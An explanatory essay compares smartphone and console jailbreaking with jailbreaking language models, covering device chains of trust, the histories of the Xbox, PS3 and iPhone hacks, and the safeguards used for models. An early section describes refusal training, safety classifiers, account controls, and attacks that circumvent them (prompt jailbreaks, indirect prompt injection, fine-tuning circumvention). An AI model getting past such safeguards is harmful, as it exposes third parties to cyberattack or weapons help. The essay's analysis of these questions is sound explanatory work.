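# What smartphone and console jailbreaking suggests for language model safeguards

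## What does jailbreaking mean for a device, and for a language model?

Jailbreaking means removing restrictions that a company has built into a product. The word became popular in 2007 among people who wanted to run their own software on Apple's first iPhone. Hobbyists and pirates were already doing something similar to game consoles from Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo. Large language models are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and write answers to whatever a user types. The companies that run them try to make them refuse some requests, and since the end of 2022, getting a model to answer those requests anyway has also been called jailbreaking.

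Jailbreaking a device and jailbreaking a language model have little in common technically. A device jailbreak removes a maker's restriction on what software a phone or console will run. A model jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Device makers have dealt with jailbreaks for almost twenty years, counting only from the iPhone, while model developers, the companies that train and deploy language models, have dealt with them for about four.

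### How a device lock works

A locked phone or console runs only software that its maker has approved. The maker usually marks its approval with a digital signature, so that nobody else can forge it. The maker keeps a secret number, the private key, and uses it to compute a signature for each program it releases. The device holds a matching public key, which can verify a signature but cannot produce one. If anyone later alters the program, even by a single character, the signature no longer matches and the program does not start.

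The program that checks other software is itself software, so anyone who could replace it could remove the check. Device makers therefore start from code that nobody can replace. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes the sequence for an iPhone. When the owner switches the phone on, the main processor first runs the boot ROM, a program written into the chip at the factory that nobody, including Apple, can change later. The boot ROM contains Apple's public key, which it uses to check the next program, a bootloader called iBoot. It loads iBoot only if Apple has signed it. iBoot then checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, and runs it. Phones with older chips have one more stage in between, and the part of the phone that handles the mobile network has a similar process of its own.

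Engineers call this a chain of trust. Each stage depends on the one before it, except the first, the boot ROM, which the phone runs without checking. If a later stage fails its check, startup stops, and the owner has to connect the phone to a computer and restore it to factory settings.

Apps come at the end of the chain. Once the kernel is running, it controls which of them may start. Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS* says that all executable code must be signed with a certificate issued by Apple. This requirement, called code signing, is the only part of the chain that most owners ever run into. Apple signs its own apps, such as Mail and Safari. Outside developers have to register and prove their identity before they get a certificate, and a business can apply for separate permission to put in-house apps on its employees' phones. According to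 Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS*, the system continues to check apps after installation, verifying each page of executable memory as it loads to make sure that nobody has modified the app.

Consoles adopted the same design more slowly. The Atari 2600 of 1977 ran any cartridge with the right connector, as the engineer Sergio Prado recounts in *Breaking the console*. In 1985 Nintendo put a chip in its NES console and a matching chip in every licensed cartridge, and the console kept resetting if the two did not match. Sony's first PlayStation, in 1994, checked for a signal on the disc that ordinary CD writers could not reproduce. Both methods checked the cartridge or disc, not the code on it. Microsoft's original Xbox, in 2001, was one of the first major consoles with a cryptographic chain. A hidden boot block verified the bootloader, which verified the kernel, which checked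 signatures on the software it loaded.

A device jailbreak disables one of the checks that control which software the device runs. On the iPhone, as Vice's *The Life, Death, and Legacy of iPhone Jailbreaking* explains, it means using one or more bugs to disable the enforcement of code signing, so that the phone will run programs Apple never approved. A working method of doing this is called an exploit. Whether the device maker can fix the flaw in devices it has already sold depends on where the flaw is. The kernel is ordinary software, so an update removes a kernel flaw from every phone that installs it, but a flaw in the boot ROM lasts as long as the chip does. Researchers disclosed a boot ROM flaw in the original Nintendo Switch in 2018, and Prado notes that Nintendo could correct it only in later hardware, so the millions of consoles already sold kept it.

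Early iPhones also had a carrier lock, which was separate from code signing. In the United States, Apple sold the first model for use only with AT&T, and the chip that handled the mobile network enforced this restriction. In August 2007, seventeen-year-old George Hotz showed an iPhone working on a rival network. That made him famous, but Vice points out that it "wasn't technically a jailbreak". Hotz had freed the phone from its carrier, which people usually call unlocking, but Apple still controlled what software it could run.

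### What restrains a language model

A language model has no equivalent of the chain of trust. A signature check either accepts or rejects a program, and it gives the same program the same result every time. Requests to a model are made in ordinary language, and the same request can be worded in endless ways, so no one can list the approved ones in advance. Model developers instead combine several measures, together called the model's safeguards, each of which they know to be imperfect. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review for policymakers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy "defence-in-depth" and divides it into measures during training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards.

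Refusal training is the measure closest to the model. After a model has learned from general text, the developer trains it further on sample conversations to make it more likely to decline certain requests. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released at the end of November 2022, had been trained this way. In *A new AI game*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) described asking it that week for ideas for crimes. It declined and suggested that a user who felt upset talk to a friend or seek professional help. However, how likely a trained model is to decline can still vary with the wording of the request and what came earlier in the conversation.

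Safety classifiers are a layer separate from the model they guard, so the developer can retrain them without retraining the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a statement about one of the company's Claude models, describes them as smaller AI systems that work during the conversation and detect when a user asks for something potentially harmful or when the model begins to produce it. The classifier then blocks the response. With Fable 5, the user gets a notice, and the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. Classifiers also miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones.

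The remaining layer is control of accounts. Commercial models mostly run on computers that the developer runs or rents, so the developer can search past use for patterns of abuse and act against the customer. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it warns or suspends users who keep prompting its models in ways that violate its policies, and that it may ban them (Rachel Metz, 2023, *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*). Console makers have similar control where a console depends on an online service. According to Prado, the owner of a jailbroken PlayStation 4 loses access to Sony's network.

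Developers also use accounts to control who gets which version of a model. In June 2026 Anthropic released two products built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with the strongest safeguards the company had yet applied. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of vetted partners for defensive cybersecurity. This kind of arrangement is called trusted access. Controlling access also lets a developer withdraw a model altogether. Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either product. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

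All of this assumes that the model runs on the developer's servers. Some developers publish open weights, meaning that the model's parameters can be downloaded. Whoever runs a downloaded copy can leave out the classifiers and train the model to stop refusing requests.

### What counts as a model jailbreak

In its glossary of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's own user uses prompts to get round restrictions on what the model may output. The definition excludes two other attacks that are often called jailbreaking. One is indirect prompt injection, in which somebody other than the user plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, and the user may well be the victim. The other is further training that strips out refusals, which NIST calls "fine-tuning circumvention".

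Fine-tuning a model to circumvent its safeguards is in one respect closer to phone jailbreaking, because both alter the product. A model jailbreak in NIST's sense leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the next customer faces the same safeguards.

Model jailbreaks also differ in how much they allow. Once an iPhone no longer enforces code signing, it will run almost any compatible program its owner chooses, but a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards may work for one question and fail on the next. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unblock a specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unblock an entire class of harmful behaviours. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, uses "universal" in nearly the same way, for an attack that works on a given model across a range of malicious requests.

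### How the word passed from phones to chatbots

The word "jailbreaking" may be older than the iPhone. An early version of Wikipedia's *Jailbreak (computer science)* suggests that it may have begun with Unix, an operating system in which an administrator can confine a program to a "jail", a closed-off part of the file system. In 2007, a member of one of the first iPhone hacking groups posted a set of 74-step instructions, and according to Vice, the excitement that followed made "jailbreaking" the popular term. Owners of Sony's PlayStation Portable also used it.

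On December 4, 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT's release, Willison wrote that people were already calling it "jailbreaking" when they talked the model out of a refusal. The following April, Metz described a website that collected such prompts and explained the name as a homage to the ways people got round restrictions on devices like the iPhone. The academic survey *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024) introduces the model sense of the term by first giving the device sense.

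A post on the forum LessWrong, *Stop calling it “jailbreaking” ChatGPT*, called the word "a terrible term" because a jail implies a prisoner. The post argues that the word suggests the polite chatbot hides a true character that the right prompt releases, when a language model has no true character and will produce one voice as readily as another. One reply in the same discussion was that the purpose is still to remove limits, whatever else the prompt does to the model's behaviour.

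The objection is a good one about personality, because we learn nothing about a chatbot when it speaks like a villain after a villainous prompt. It is weaker about knowledge and skill. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the forbidden information it extracted with universal jailbreaks was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would have supplied. In those cases, the jailbreaks unlocked an ability that the model already had and that the developer had chosen not to offer.

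### What each lock protects

A lock keeps somebody out for the benefit of somebody else, and the parties differ from one lock to the next.

| Product | What the lock protects | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | The device maker's income from its app store | Rival stores, and owners and developers who would go round the official one |
| Console | Sales of games and the maker's control over who may publish them | People who copy games; unlicensed publishers |
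| Phone tied to a carrier | The carrier's contract | Owners who want to use another network |
| Phone | The owner's own data and security | Authors of malicious apps |
| Language model | Third parties, such as the targets of a cyberattack or a weapon | Users who want help to cause harm |
| Language model | Users themselves | Harmful answers, including ones they ask for |
| Language model | The developer's reputation | Users and journalists who draw out offensive answers and publish them |

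The evidence for these entries is uneven, partly because companies prefer to discuss only some of their reasons. The console makers' reasons are fairly clear. Prado traces Nintendo's chip to the North American market crash of 1983, which a flood of poor games helped cause, and Sony's disc check to the spread of cheap CD writers.

Apple gives security as its reason for locking the iPhone. It contrasts its own system with mobile platforms that let people install "potentially malicious unsigned apps" from websites, and says that outside the European Union every app has to come from its App Store. The danger is real, since Vice mentions the theft of hundreds of thousands of passwords from jailbroken phones. The first row of the table is an inference from Apple's commission on many App Store sales. But that commission can't explain how the lock began, because the iPhone was closed to outside software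 in 2007 and the App Store opened only in 2008.

For models, public bodies put the protection of third parties first. The UK AI Security Institute names malicious cyber activity and weapons development as the misuse that safeguards should prevent, and NIST gives restrictions against "harm to others" as its standard example. Metz also lists hate speech among the things chatbots are built to avoid. It belongs partly in the last row, because an offensive answer embarrasses the company whose name is on the product.

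### The points of comparison

The comparison between devices and models covers five points. The first is motive, which includes who tries to get past a restriction and whether they want a feature, free games, money, a reputation or the means to hurt someone. The second is how the company defends itself, from repairing a flaw to cutting off a customer, and how that affects people who never meant to break anything. The third is disclosure, where someone who has found a way in must decide whether to publish it, report it privately, sell it or keep quiet. The fourth is whether the law forbids or permits the act, and whether a rule written for copyright and consumer electronics applies to a conversation with a chatbot. The last is how jailbreaking ends, including whether one side wins, whether demand disappears, and what happens to the people who were good at it.

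## Who broke the locks on phones and consoles, and why?

The people who broke device locks usually had more than one reason. Some wanted features that the product lacked, a different phone network, or a cheap computer that would run the free operating system Linux. Some wanted games without paying for them. Many enjoyed the puzzle and the fame of solving it first. A few objected on principle to a company deciding what its customers could install, and some made money. It matters which motives led to most of the lock-breaking, because a device maker can satisfy people who want a missing feature by adding it, but it can't satisfy people who want its games for free.

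### The iPhone's first hackers

The first iPhone lacked features that much cheaper phones had. Jay Freeman, a software engineer who became one of the best-known iPhone jailbreakers, told Vice that it came with no games when every other phone had Snake, and that owners couldn't mute particular contacts at certain times of day. They couldn't choose a wallpaper either. After Apple released the second version of its software, people kept jailbreaking to get themes and copy-and-paste.

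Other owners mainly wanted to leave AT&T. George Hotz spent 500 hours on his 2007 unlock, with help from other hackers online. A wealthy entrepreneur traded him a sports car for the phone. Apple's share price rose the day the news broke, and analysts attributed this to people learning that they could have an iPhone without AT&T. AT&T had reason to dislike unlocking, but unlocking may have helped Apple sell phones.

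A group called the iPhone Dev Team, which had no connection with Apple's developers, worked on breaking the restriction on software. David Wang, who later joined, was a college student who couldn't afford an iPhone, so he planned to buy the cheaper iPod Touch and hoped to make internet calls on it. The published instructions for accessing the iPhone's software worked only with a Mac, so Wang wrote the 74-step instructions for Windows users and posted them a few weeks after Hotz's unlock. In October 2007 a website called JailbreakMe made it possible to jailbreak the phone just by visiting a page on it, and pranksters did this to the display models in Apple's shops.

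Freeman opened Cydia, a store for jailbroken phones, in February 2008, before Apple had an App Store. Besides apps, Cydia offered "tweaks" that changed the system itself, such as a new layout for the home screen. By 2011, Freeman said, it had 4.5 million weekly users and took in $250,000 a year, most of which went back into supporting the developers and tools around it. He also had political reasons. That year he told The Washington Post that the point was "to fight against the corporate overlord".

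The iPhone Dev Team lived on donations and outside jobs, so money explains little of its work. A former Apple employee told Vice that the early jailbreakers did it for fun, the challenge and the camaraderie, and that many were young and had a lot of spare time. One member was an Apple engineer, whom Vice identified as Ben Byer, known online as bushing. Wang said the other members learned about his Apple job only later. Byer later hacked consoles, including the PlayStation 3.

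### One Xbox, several kinds of hacker

Microsoft's first Xbox attracted people who had little interest in games. *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005) explains that the console was essentially a PC, which Microsoft sold at a subsidised price because it expected to earn the money back on games. Even four years after its release, the Xbox was a bargain at $149 for a small, quiet computer that plugged into a television. Microsoft lost money on anyone who bought one to run Linux and never bought a game.

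According to Steil, one of the Xbox's Linux hackers, Microsoft wanted to keep Linux, unlicensed software and copied games off the console. One security system blocked all of them by allowing only software that came from Microsoft and was on its original disc. This was simpler to build than separate protections. It also gave Linux enthusiasts, hobby programmers and pirates, who otherwise had little in common, a reason to attack the same lock. IEEE Spectrum's *How Sony's Antipiracy Approach Made It a Hacker Target* points out that when players modify a console to run homebrew or Linux, they also disable its copy protection.

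*Players Analysis*, a 2007 Stanford student project by Daniel Vogel and Daniel Espinosa, groups the people involved with the Xbox by what they did. A few highly skilled hackers found the flaws, usually because they were interested in how the machine worked. The best known was Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a doctoral student at MIT, who extracted the console's secret startup code. Others profited from such findings by selling modchips, small circuit boards that owners soldered into the console to defeat its checks.

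Homebrew developers wrote the software that made a modified Xbox worth having, including a media player and programs that imitated older consoles. They worked in small groups, usually of five or fewer, and their only reward was recognition. One sixteen-year-old told Vogel and Espinosa that it was like a job and took up almost all his time.

The last group copied games and released them online, competing to be first. Some of these teams were active before anyone had broken the Xbox's lock. They claimed to be supplying hackers with test material, but they continued long after the hackers had succeeded.

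### Steil's table of devices

In 2007 Steil presented a table of hacked devices at the Chaos Communication Congress, an annual hacker conference in Berlin. He updated it in a 2010 blog post, *Playstation 3 Hacking*, and again that December for *Console Hacking 2010*, a talk at the congress by bushing, marcan and colleagues. The version below follows the December slides but simplifies the technical terms. A hypervisor is a layer of software that supervises the operating system.

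| Device | Year | Protection | Time to first hack | Motive | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 | 1999 | Not known | Not known | Piracy | None |
| dbox2 (pay-TV receiver) | 2000 | Signed kernel | 3 months | Linux | Free pay TV |
| GameCube | 2001 | Encrypted startup | 12 months | Homebrew | Piracy |
| Xbox | 2001 | Encrypted and signed startup, signed programs | 4 months | Linux, homebrew | Piracy |
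| iPod | 2001 | Checksum | Under 12 months | Linux | None |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | Signed and encrypted programs | 6 months | Homebrew | Piracy |
| PlayStation Portable | 2004 | Signed startup and programs | 2 months | Homebrew | Piracy |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | Encrypted and signed startup and programs, encrypted memory, hypervisor, fuses against downgrading | 12 months | Linux, homebrew | Leaked keys |
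| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | Encrypted and signed startup and programs, hypervisor, fuses, isolated processor | 4 years, or 12 months after Sony closed it | Homebrew, piracy | Piracy |
| Wii | 2006 | Encrypted startup | 1 month | Linux | Piracy |
| Apple TV | 2007 | Signed bootloader | 2 weeks | Linux | Piracy of Apple's media software |
| iPhone | 2007 | Signed and encrypted startup and programs | 11 days | Homebrew, carrier unlocking | Piracy |
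| iPad | 2010 | Signed and encrypted startup and programs | 1 day | Homebrew | Piracy |

Steil thought that better protection tended to last longer. The GameCube's protection was weak but still lasted a year, which he attributed to hackers preferring the more powerful Xbox, released at about the same time. Hackers had also begun to break devices faster, and he thought this was probably because more people were trying.

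He concluded that hobbyists did the hard work because they wanted to run Linux or their own programs, and that companies usually turned their discoveries into products afterwards. He also concluded that piracy was a side effect, because a console that will run a hobbyist's program will generally run a copied game. If both conclusions are right, a device maker that lets hobbyists run their own software gives the people most capable of breaking its lock little reason to do so, and pirates can't build on their work.

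### The PlayStation 3

Sony's PlayStation 3 went on sale in 2006 with a menu option called "Install Other OS", which let owners install Linux. According to Steil, Sony also sponsored adapting Linux to the console. Siliconera quotes Phil Harrison, then a senior Sony executive, as saying in 2007 that he fully supported "game development at home". Linux ran under a hypervisor that blocked access to some of the hardware, particularly the 3D graphics, but this limited access seems to have been enough for most of the people who cared.

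In September 2009 Sony launched a slimmer model without the option. In January 2010 Hotz announced that he had got past the hypervisor on an older console. According to LinuxSecurity's *Three Years Later the PS3 Gets Hacked*, he wrote on his blog that the PlayStation 3 had lasted three years, two months and eleven days, and called it "a pretty secure system". His method was unreliable and needed awkward extra hardware, and it did not lead directly to a working jailbreak.

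Sony responded by removing Linux from the consoles it had already sold. On March 28, it announced in PlayStation Blog's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010) that an update on April 1 would disable the option because of "security concerns". Owners could refuse the update, but they would lose access to Sony's online network and couldn't play any new game or film that required the update. Owners who accepted lost access to whatever they had stored under Linux, unless they had made a copy first. The post drew more than 7,000 comments, and most of the surviving ones are angry. One owner wrote that they had never pirated a game, had bought the console partly for Linux, and no longer trusted Sony.

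In August 2010 an Australian company announced PSJailbreak, a USB device that let a PlayStation 3 run both homebrew and copied games. Hobbyists soon figured out how it worked and published their own versions. On December 29, at the Berlin congress, bushing and other members of the group fail0verflow announced that they could recover several of the private keys Sony used to sign its software. Days later Hotz published another key and invited all three console makers to contact him if they wanted their next console to be secure, because "it'd be fun to be on the other side" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3*, 2011). Sony sued him and settled in April 2011.

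The hackers blamed Sony for the break-in. In their talk, bushing, Sven and colleagues argued that nobody had seriously attacked the PlayStation 3 while it ran Linux. They said the owners who used Linux were the ones with the skill to break the console, and that Sony gave them a motive by removing the option. Steil went further and wrote that the PlayStation 3 would have been the first system never to get hacked if Sony had kept the option.

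### Problems with the thesis

The first objection readers raised under Steil's post was that Sony's removal of Linux from existing consoles can't have been Hotz's reason, because he announced his hack in January 2010 and Sony removed Linux that April. One reply was that Hotz had started because the slim model never had Linux, and was looking for flaws it might share with the older model. But Hotz told the BBC, in an interview republished by MyJoyOnline, that he began in the summer of 2009, and the slim model didn't go on sale until that September. He also gave a simpler reason, curiosity, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *PlayStation 3 hack could be online within weeks*.

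The timing of PSJailbreak is no clearer. The device appeared less than five months after Sony removed the Linux option, and one commenter doubted that anybody could find a flaw, build a product around it and arrange to sell it that quickly. Its makers may have started when the slim model came out, or for reasons unrelated to Linux. Another commenter said that Hotz had broken in using the Linux option. If so, the option gave one very capable person a place to start, even though it gave most hobbyists less reason to attack the console.

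Steil's figure of 12 months for the PlayStation 3 counts from when Sony closed the system, which puts the console level with the similarly protected Xbox 360. That starting point is right only if nobody had much reason to attack the console earlier, which is the point in dispute.

Several commenters rejected the idea that piracy was a side effect. One asked why teams would develop modchips and sell them for $150 if they didn't expect pirates to buy them, and said that some of the people behind "Linux" hacks also belonged to groups that released copied games. The same commenter admitted developing a hack for piracy and adding some measures against copying as legal cover. An anonymous confession is not strong evidence, but it shows why a hacker's stated motive needs some checking, since hackers who may face a lawsuit have good reason to say they wanted to run Linux.

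Felix Domke, who had hacked the Xbox 360, replied to these comments that the first hack usually came from people with no interest in the business side, and that sellers arrived afterwards. He accepted PSJailbreak and probably the PlayStation 2 as exceptions. According to a further reply, finding a flaw takes luck, and few people will invest money before they know one exists.

In 2006 hackers altered the software in the Xbox 360's disc drive so that it would accept copied games. The change did not help homebrew, and it came before the Xbox 360 hack listed in Steil's table. Domke explained that Steil had left out the drive hack because it was separate and did not let the console run new code, and suggested that the table perhaps needed another row for it. In December the fail0verflow speakers also left it out, saying openly that they did not care about piracy and wanted to run their own code.

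Steil's entry for the Wii has a similar problem, which the commenters missed. It lists the console as hacked after one month, with "Linux" as the motive, but one month fits the drive chips for copied games better than it fits Linux. The speakers in December recalled that those chips had been around from the beginning, and that bushing first demonstrated unapproved code on a Wii at the 2007 congress, about a year after the console's release.

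With these corrections, copying came before homebrew, or at the same time, on four of the table's six home consoles: the PlayStation 2, the Wii, the Xbox 360 and the PlayStation 3. This weakens the claim that piracy was a side effect more than the claim that hobbyists did most of the hard work. Taking control of a console is a much bigger achievement than fooling its disc drive into accepting a copy, and hobbyists still deserve most of the credit for it.

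Steil's list of thirteen devices supports some of his conclusions better than others. Hackers had broken all thirteen by the end of 2010, including some with elaborate protection, so a company that sold a popular locked device in those years should have expected somebody to break it. However, Steil chose the devices himself, and a locked device that nobody wanted to open would probably not have made the list. He also judged the motives himself, and he told the audience in December that "correlation is not causation".

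The prediction that the PlayStation 3 would never have been broken is based on a single console, which also had some of the best protection in the table. The PlayStation 2, in the first row, is a counterexample. Steil noted in 2005 that Sony officially supported Linux on that console too, and pirates broke it anyway. He argued at the time that Linux support had kept the open-source hackers away and so given Sony more time, and the evidence supports that claim much better.

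### What researchers found

Business scholars became interested in these hackers because they resembled the inventive customers companies like to learn from, except that companies hadn't asked for their help. Ethan Mollick studied them for his MIT master's thesis, *Innovations from the underground* (2004), and described their work as "parasitic innovation", driven by usefulness, curiosity and occasionally anger. His later article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *Tapping Into the Underground*, drew on message boards and interviews to divide them into "elites", who understand a system well enough to make it do new things, and "kiddies", who only use the tools that elites make. He thought companies were wrong to treat the two groups alike.

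In *Harnessing the Hackers*, Stephen Flowers (2006) used the term "outlaw innovation" and defined outlaw users as people who oppose or ignore the limits that products, standards or laws set for them. The definition covers people who share music illegally and people who break into other people's computers. Flowers thought such a small number of skilled people mattered to companies because the internet let one person's modification reach everyone who owned the product.

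Mollick and Flowers studied individual cases. The best source for numbers is *Outlaw Community Innovations* by Celine Schulz and Stefan Wagner (2008), which reports a spring 2005 survey of visitors to two websites for people with modified Xboxes. The survey received 2,256 responses, all from men and boys, with an average age of 23. About a fifth, whom Schulz and Wagner called innovators, had contributed to unauthorised software. The rest, the adopters, used what others had written.

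Almost 95% of the respondents had installed the homebrew media player, which did far more with music and films than Microsoft's own software. This is good evidence that they wanted features Microsoft hadn't provided. But they also wanted free games. On average they owned about 53 games, of which only 13 were originals. The ability to play pirated games was an important or very important reason for 66% of adopters and 58% of innovators. The fun of hacking was an equally rated reason for 63% of adopters and 78% of innovators.

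Steil's division between hobbyists who create and pirates who take advantage therefore looks too neat, because many people were both. The two groups differed in emphasis, but more than half of the people who wrote homebrew also wanted to play copied games, and their attitudes to copyright did not differ significantly from those of the adopters.

In the survey, 96% of innovators agreed that they wrote software because it was fun, 88% because it improved their programming and 87% because they liked solving problems together. Only 45% said they did it for prestige among Xbox hackers. Mollick had given reputation a larger role, and the survey may understate its importance because people don't readily admit to wanting admiration.

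The survey is weaker evidence about who first broke the lock. Only 22% of the innovators, or about 100 people, had worked on tools for defeating the console's security, and the survey took place more than three years after the first hacks. The respondents were also volunteers, and one of the two websites was the home of the Xbox Linux project, so the sample probably overrepresented Linux enthusiasts.

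In one of Flowers's cases, the device maker ended up providing what its hackers had built. Sony's Aibo, a robot dog released in 1999, could do rather little, and a hobbyist known as AiboPet wrote programs that extended it, including one that made it dance. In 2001 Sony demanded that he remove some of the files. He closed the disputed parts of his websites, but other owners took his side and Sony withdrew its objections. The next year Sony published a development kit, and in 2004 it gave registered owners a free set of tools much like AiboPet's, including an editor for dance routines.

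## How did device makers defend their locks?

Sony's change of mind about the Aibo was unusual. Most device makers tried to keep hackers out, but they all faced attackers who owned the device. Somebody attacking a console can take it home, open it, attach instruments to the circuit board and fail ten thousand times without the maker finding out, whereas somebody attacking a bank's computers over a network risks being noticed and cut off. If an experiment destroys the console, a replacement costs a few hundred dollars.

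In the Microsoft presentation *Hardening With Hardware*, Weston (2018) repeated the old computer security rule that once an attacker has unrestricted physical access to a machine, "it's not your computer anymore". He added that Microsoft aspired to protect machines even then. For a locked console, that meant designing most of the protection before the product went on sale, paying for it in every unit, and treating the customer as a potential attacker.

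### Patches and downgrades

The easiest defence was to fix the flaw and send out an update. iDownloadBlog's *Why iPhone jailbreaks aren’t released as frequently as they once were*, a hobbyist's account from 2024, describes the cycle. Apple released new software, hackers found a flaw in it, jailbreak developers built a tool, and Apple fixed the flaw in another update. Each round took Apple some engineering time and left jailbreakers needing a new tool. The fixes also helped other owners, since malware can often use the same flaws.

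A patch achieves little if the owner can reinstall the old version. Signature checks alone don't prevent this, because the old version carries a genuine signature from the maker. Apple therefore requires fresh permission for every installation. According to Apple's *Secure software updates*, the device sends Apple's server a measurement of each piece of software it is about to install, its chip number and a random number. If Apple still allows that version, the server signs a reply tied to that chip. The random number helps prevent anyone from saving the reply and reusing it. When Apple learns of a serious flaw in an old version, it can stop signing that version.

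This policy restricts ordinary users, who can't update without a connection to Apple and usually can't go back if they dislike the new version. From about iOS 11, released in 2017, jailbreak developers advised people to stay on old versions, which meant giving up new features and security fixes. Some apps eventually stopped supporting those versions. The iDownloadBlog writer keeps two devices, one of them jailbroken. Apple's policy made jailbreaking less convenient, but it also gave some of its keenest customers a reason to use software with publicly known flaws.

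Some patches failed. After hackers extracted the first Xbox's secret startup code, Microsoft changed the encryption key and tried to repair a faulty check. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) judged both measures failures in *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards. Microsoft had not changed the hardware that exposed the first key, so hackers could obtain the second in the same way, and the repaired check had its own weakness. Sony also had trouble securing the PlayStation 3 after hackers recovered its signing keys. *Breaking the console* explains that the consoles' startup system depended on the compromised key, so Sony could not easily revoke it.

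### Encrypted memory, hypervisors and fuses

To save money on the first Xbox, Microsoft kept the startup code in a chip next to the processor instead of paying for a custom processor with room for it. Microsoft assumed that amateurs could not afford equipment fast enough to read the connection between the two chips, but a graduate student proved that assumption wrong. For the Xbox 360, released in 2005, Microsoft paid for more custom parts and moved the startup code inside the processor.

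The Xbox 360 also encrypted programs in memory, so anyone who tapped the memory chips would see scrambled data. The encryption changed every time the console started. A hypervisor checked signatures before it allowed any code to run. It also made sure that no area of memory was both writable and executable, so a program could not write new instructions and then run them. This restriction mattered because a signature shows only where a program came from, and a signed program could still have flaws. On the first Xbox, games ran with full kernel privileges, so a flaw in a single game could give an attacker control of the whole console.

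The last of these defences was a set of fuses inside the processor. Each fuse was a tiny component that the console could change once and never change back. The startup code read the fuses to check which updates the console had received, and it refused to run software that was too old. Fuses also stored a key unique to each console, so a key extracted from one was no use on another.

Owners disagree about whether fuses are good for them. In crtasm's Hacker News thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, one commenter wanted to ban the sale of anything that contains them. Another replied that a phone or laptop without fuses would stay vulnerable forever, since an attacker could always reinstall an old, flawed version of its software. Both have a point, because the fuse that stops a thief from reinstalling that software also stops the owner from using it to get around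 the maker's locks.

The Xbox 360's protection still had gaps. Some were compromises, such as leaving textures and other game data unencrypted because the graphics chip could not read encrypted data. Others were mistakes. Hackers found a flaw in the hypervisor, and after Microsoft patched it, they found ways to reinstall the vulnerable version despite the fuses. In 2011 they published an attack on the hardware. Microsoft changed the startup software and then the circuit board, and hackers adapted several times. Harrison and colleagues report that the final board stopped the attack and is widely considered secure.

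A console's processor can check the signature on a game, but it has to rely on the disc drive to tell an original disc from a copy. Microsoft bought drives from several suppliers, and hackers broke one version after another. One later version had no protection at all, even though hackers had already broken several better-protected ones. The contest ended only when Microsoft combined a well-protected drive with a processor that resisted the hardware attack. Each redesign protected only the consoles that Microsoft had not yet sold.

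### The iPhone flaw that no update could repair

On September 27, 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for a flaw in the iPhone's boot ROM. It affected every model from the iPhone 4S of 2011 to the iPhone X of 2017, which SC Magazine put at hundreds of millions of devices. Apple could not change the boot ROM code in any of these devices. Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) noted that some affected models, such as the iPhone 8, were still on sale. The security firm urged journalists, activists and politicians to buy a phone with an A12 chip or newer.

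The iPhone flaw was of limited use to criminals. Schneier (2019), in *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking*, listed its limits, drawing on an interview with axi0mX. An attacker needed to have the phone in hand and had to run the exploit again after every restart. The exploit also did not defeat the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects the owner's most sensitive data, so a thief who didn't know the passcode was unlikely to get at what was on the phone. The flaw mainly benefited researchers and hobbyists, who gained a way into the phone that Apple could not close.

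Apple had protected the A12 and A13 chips against this flaw before axi0mX published it. VentureBeat reported that Apple did so because companies that break into phones for surveillance had been using a similar technique. But those chips had a different boot ROM flaw. The security firm Paradigm Shift published it with a working exploit on June 18, 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026). Together, the two flaws affect every iPhone from the 4S to the 11, according to TechSpot. The iPhone 11 still receives new versions of iOS, but no iOS update can fix the flaw in its chip.

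Trail of Bits gave good advice in 2019. People who followed it were protected for almost seven years, which is longer than many people keep a phone. But neither Apple nor its customers could have known in advance how long the protection would last.

### Layers of protection in iOS

As phones with the 2019 flaw went out of use, jailbreakers had to look for software flaws again, and finding them had become much harder. The A12 chip of 2018 introduced pointer authentication. Programs store the addresses of the instructions they will run next, and many exploits overwrite one of these addresses. Pointer authentication adds a cryptographic check that an altered address should fail. Apple also added protection for the kernel's memory that was meant to hold even after an attacker had found a flaw in the kernel.

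Jailbreak developers once needed only a single kernel flaw. According to iDownloadBlog, they later also needed a way past each of the other protections, all for the same version of iOS, and could release nothing if one piece was missing. The article quotes a slide the hacker Luca Todesco showed at a 2022 conference: "Apple is seriously winning." In the summer of 2024, the newest jailbreak was for iOS 16, although iOS 17 had been out for almost a year. The author attributes the decline in jailbreaking partly to Apple's hiring of hackers and its payments for bug reports, so hardening doesn't explain all of it.

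In 2025 Apple added Memory Integrity Enforcement to the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. It targets a very common flaw, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. The system labels each block of memory with a secret tag, and a program has to present the right tag to use the block. If the tags don't match, the chip denies access and the system can shut the program down. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, and a block gets a new tag when the system reuses it.

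Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* says that the work took five years and used more of the chip's area, speed and memory than Apple had ever devoted to security. During that time, the company's own hackers attacked the system, first on paper and later on prototypes. They also tried to adapt exploits that had worked against earlier iPhones, and could not get any of them to work against the new protection. Apple was assessing its own product, but rebuilding real attacks is a more demanding test than checking a list of features.

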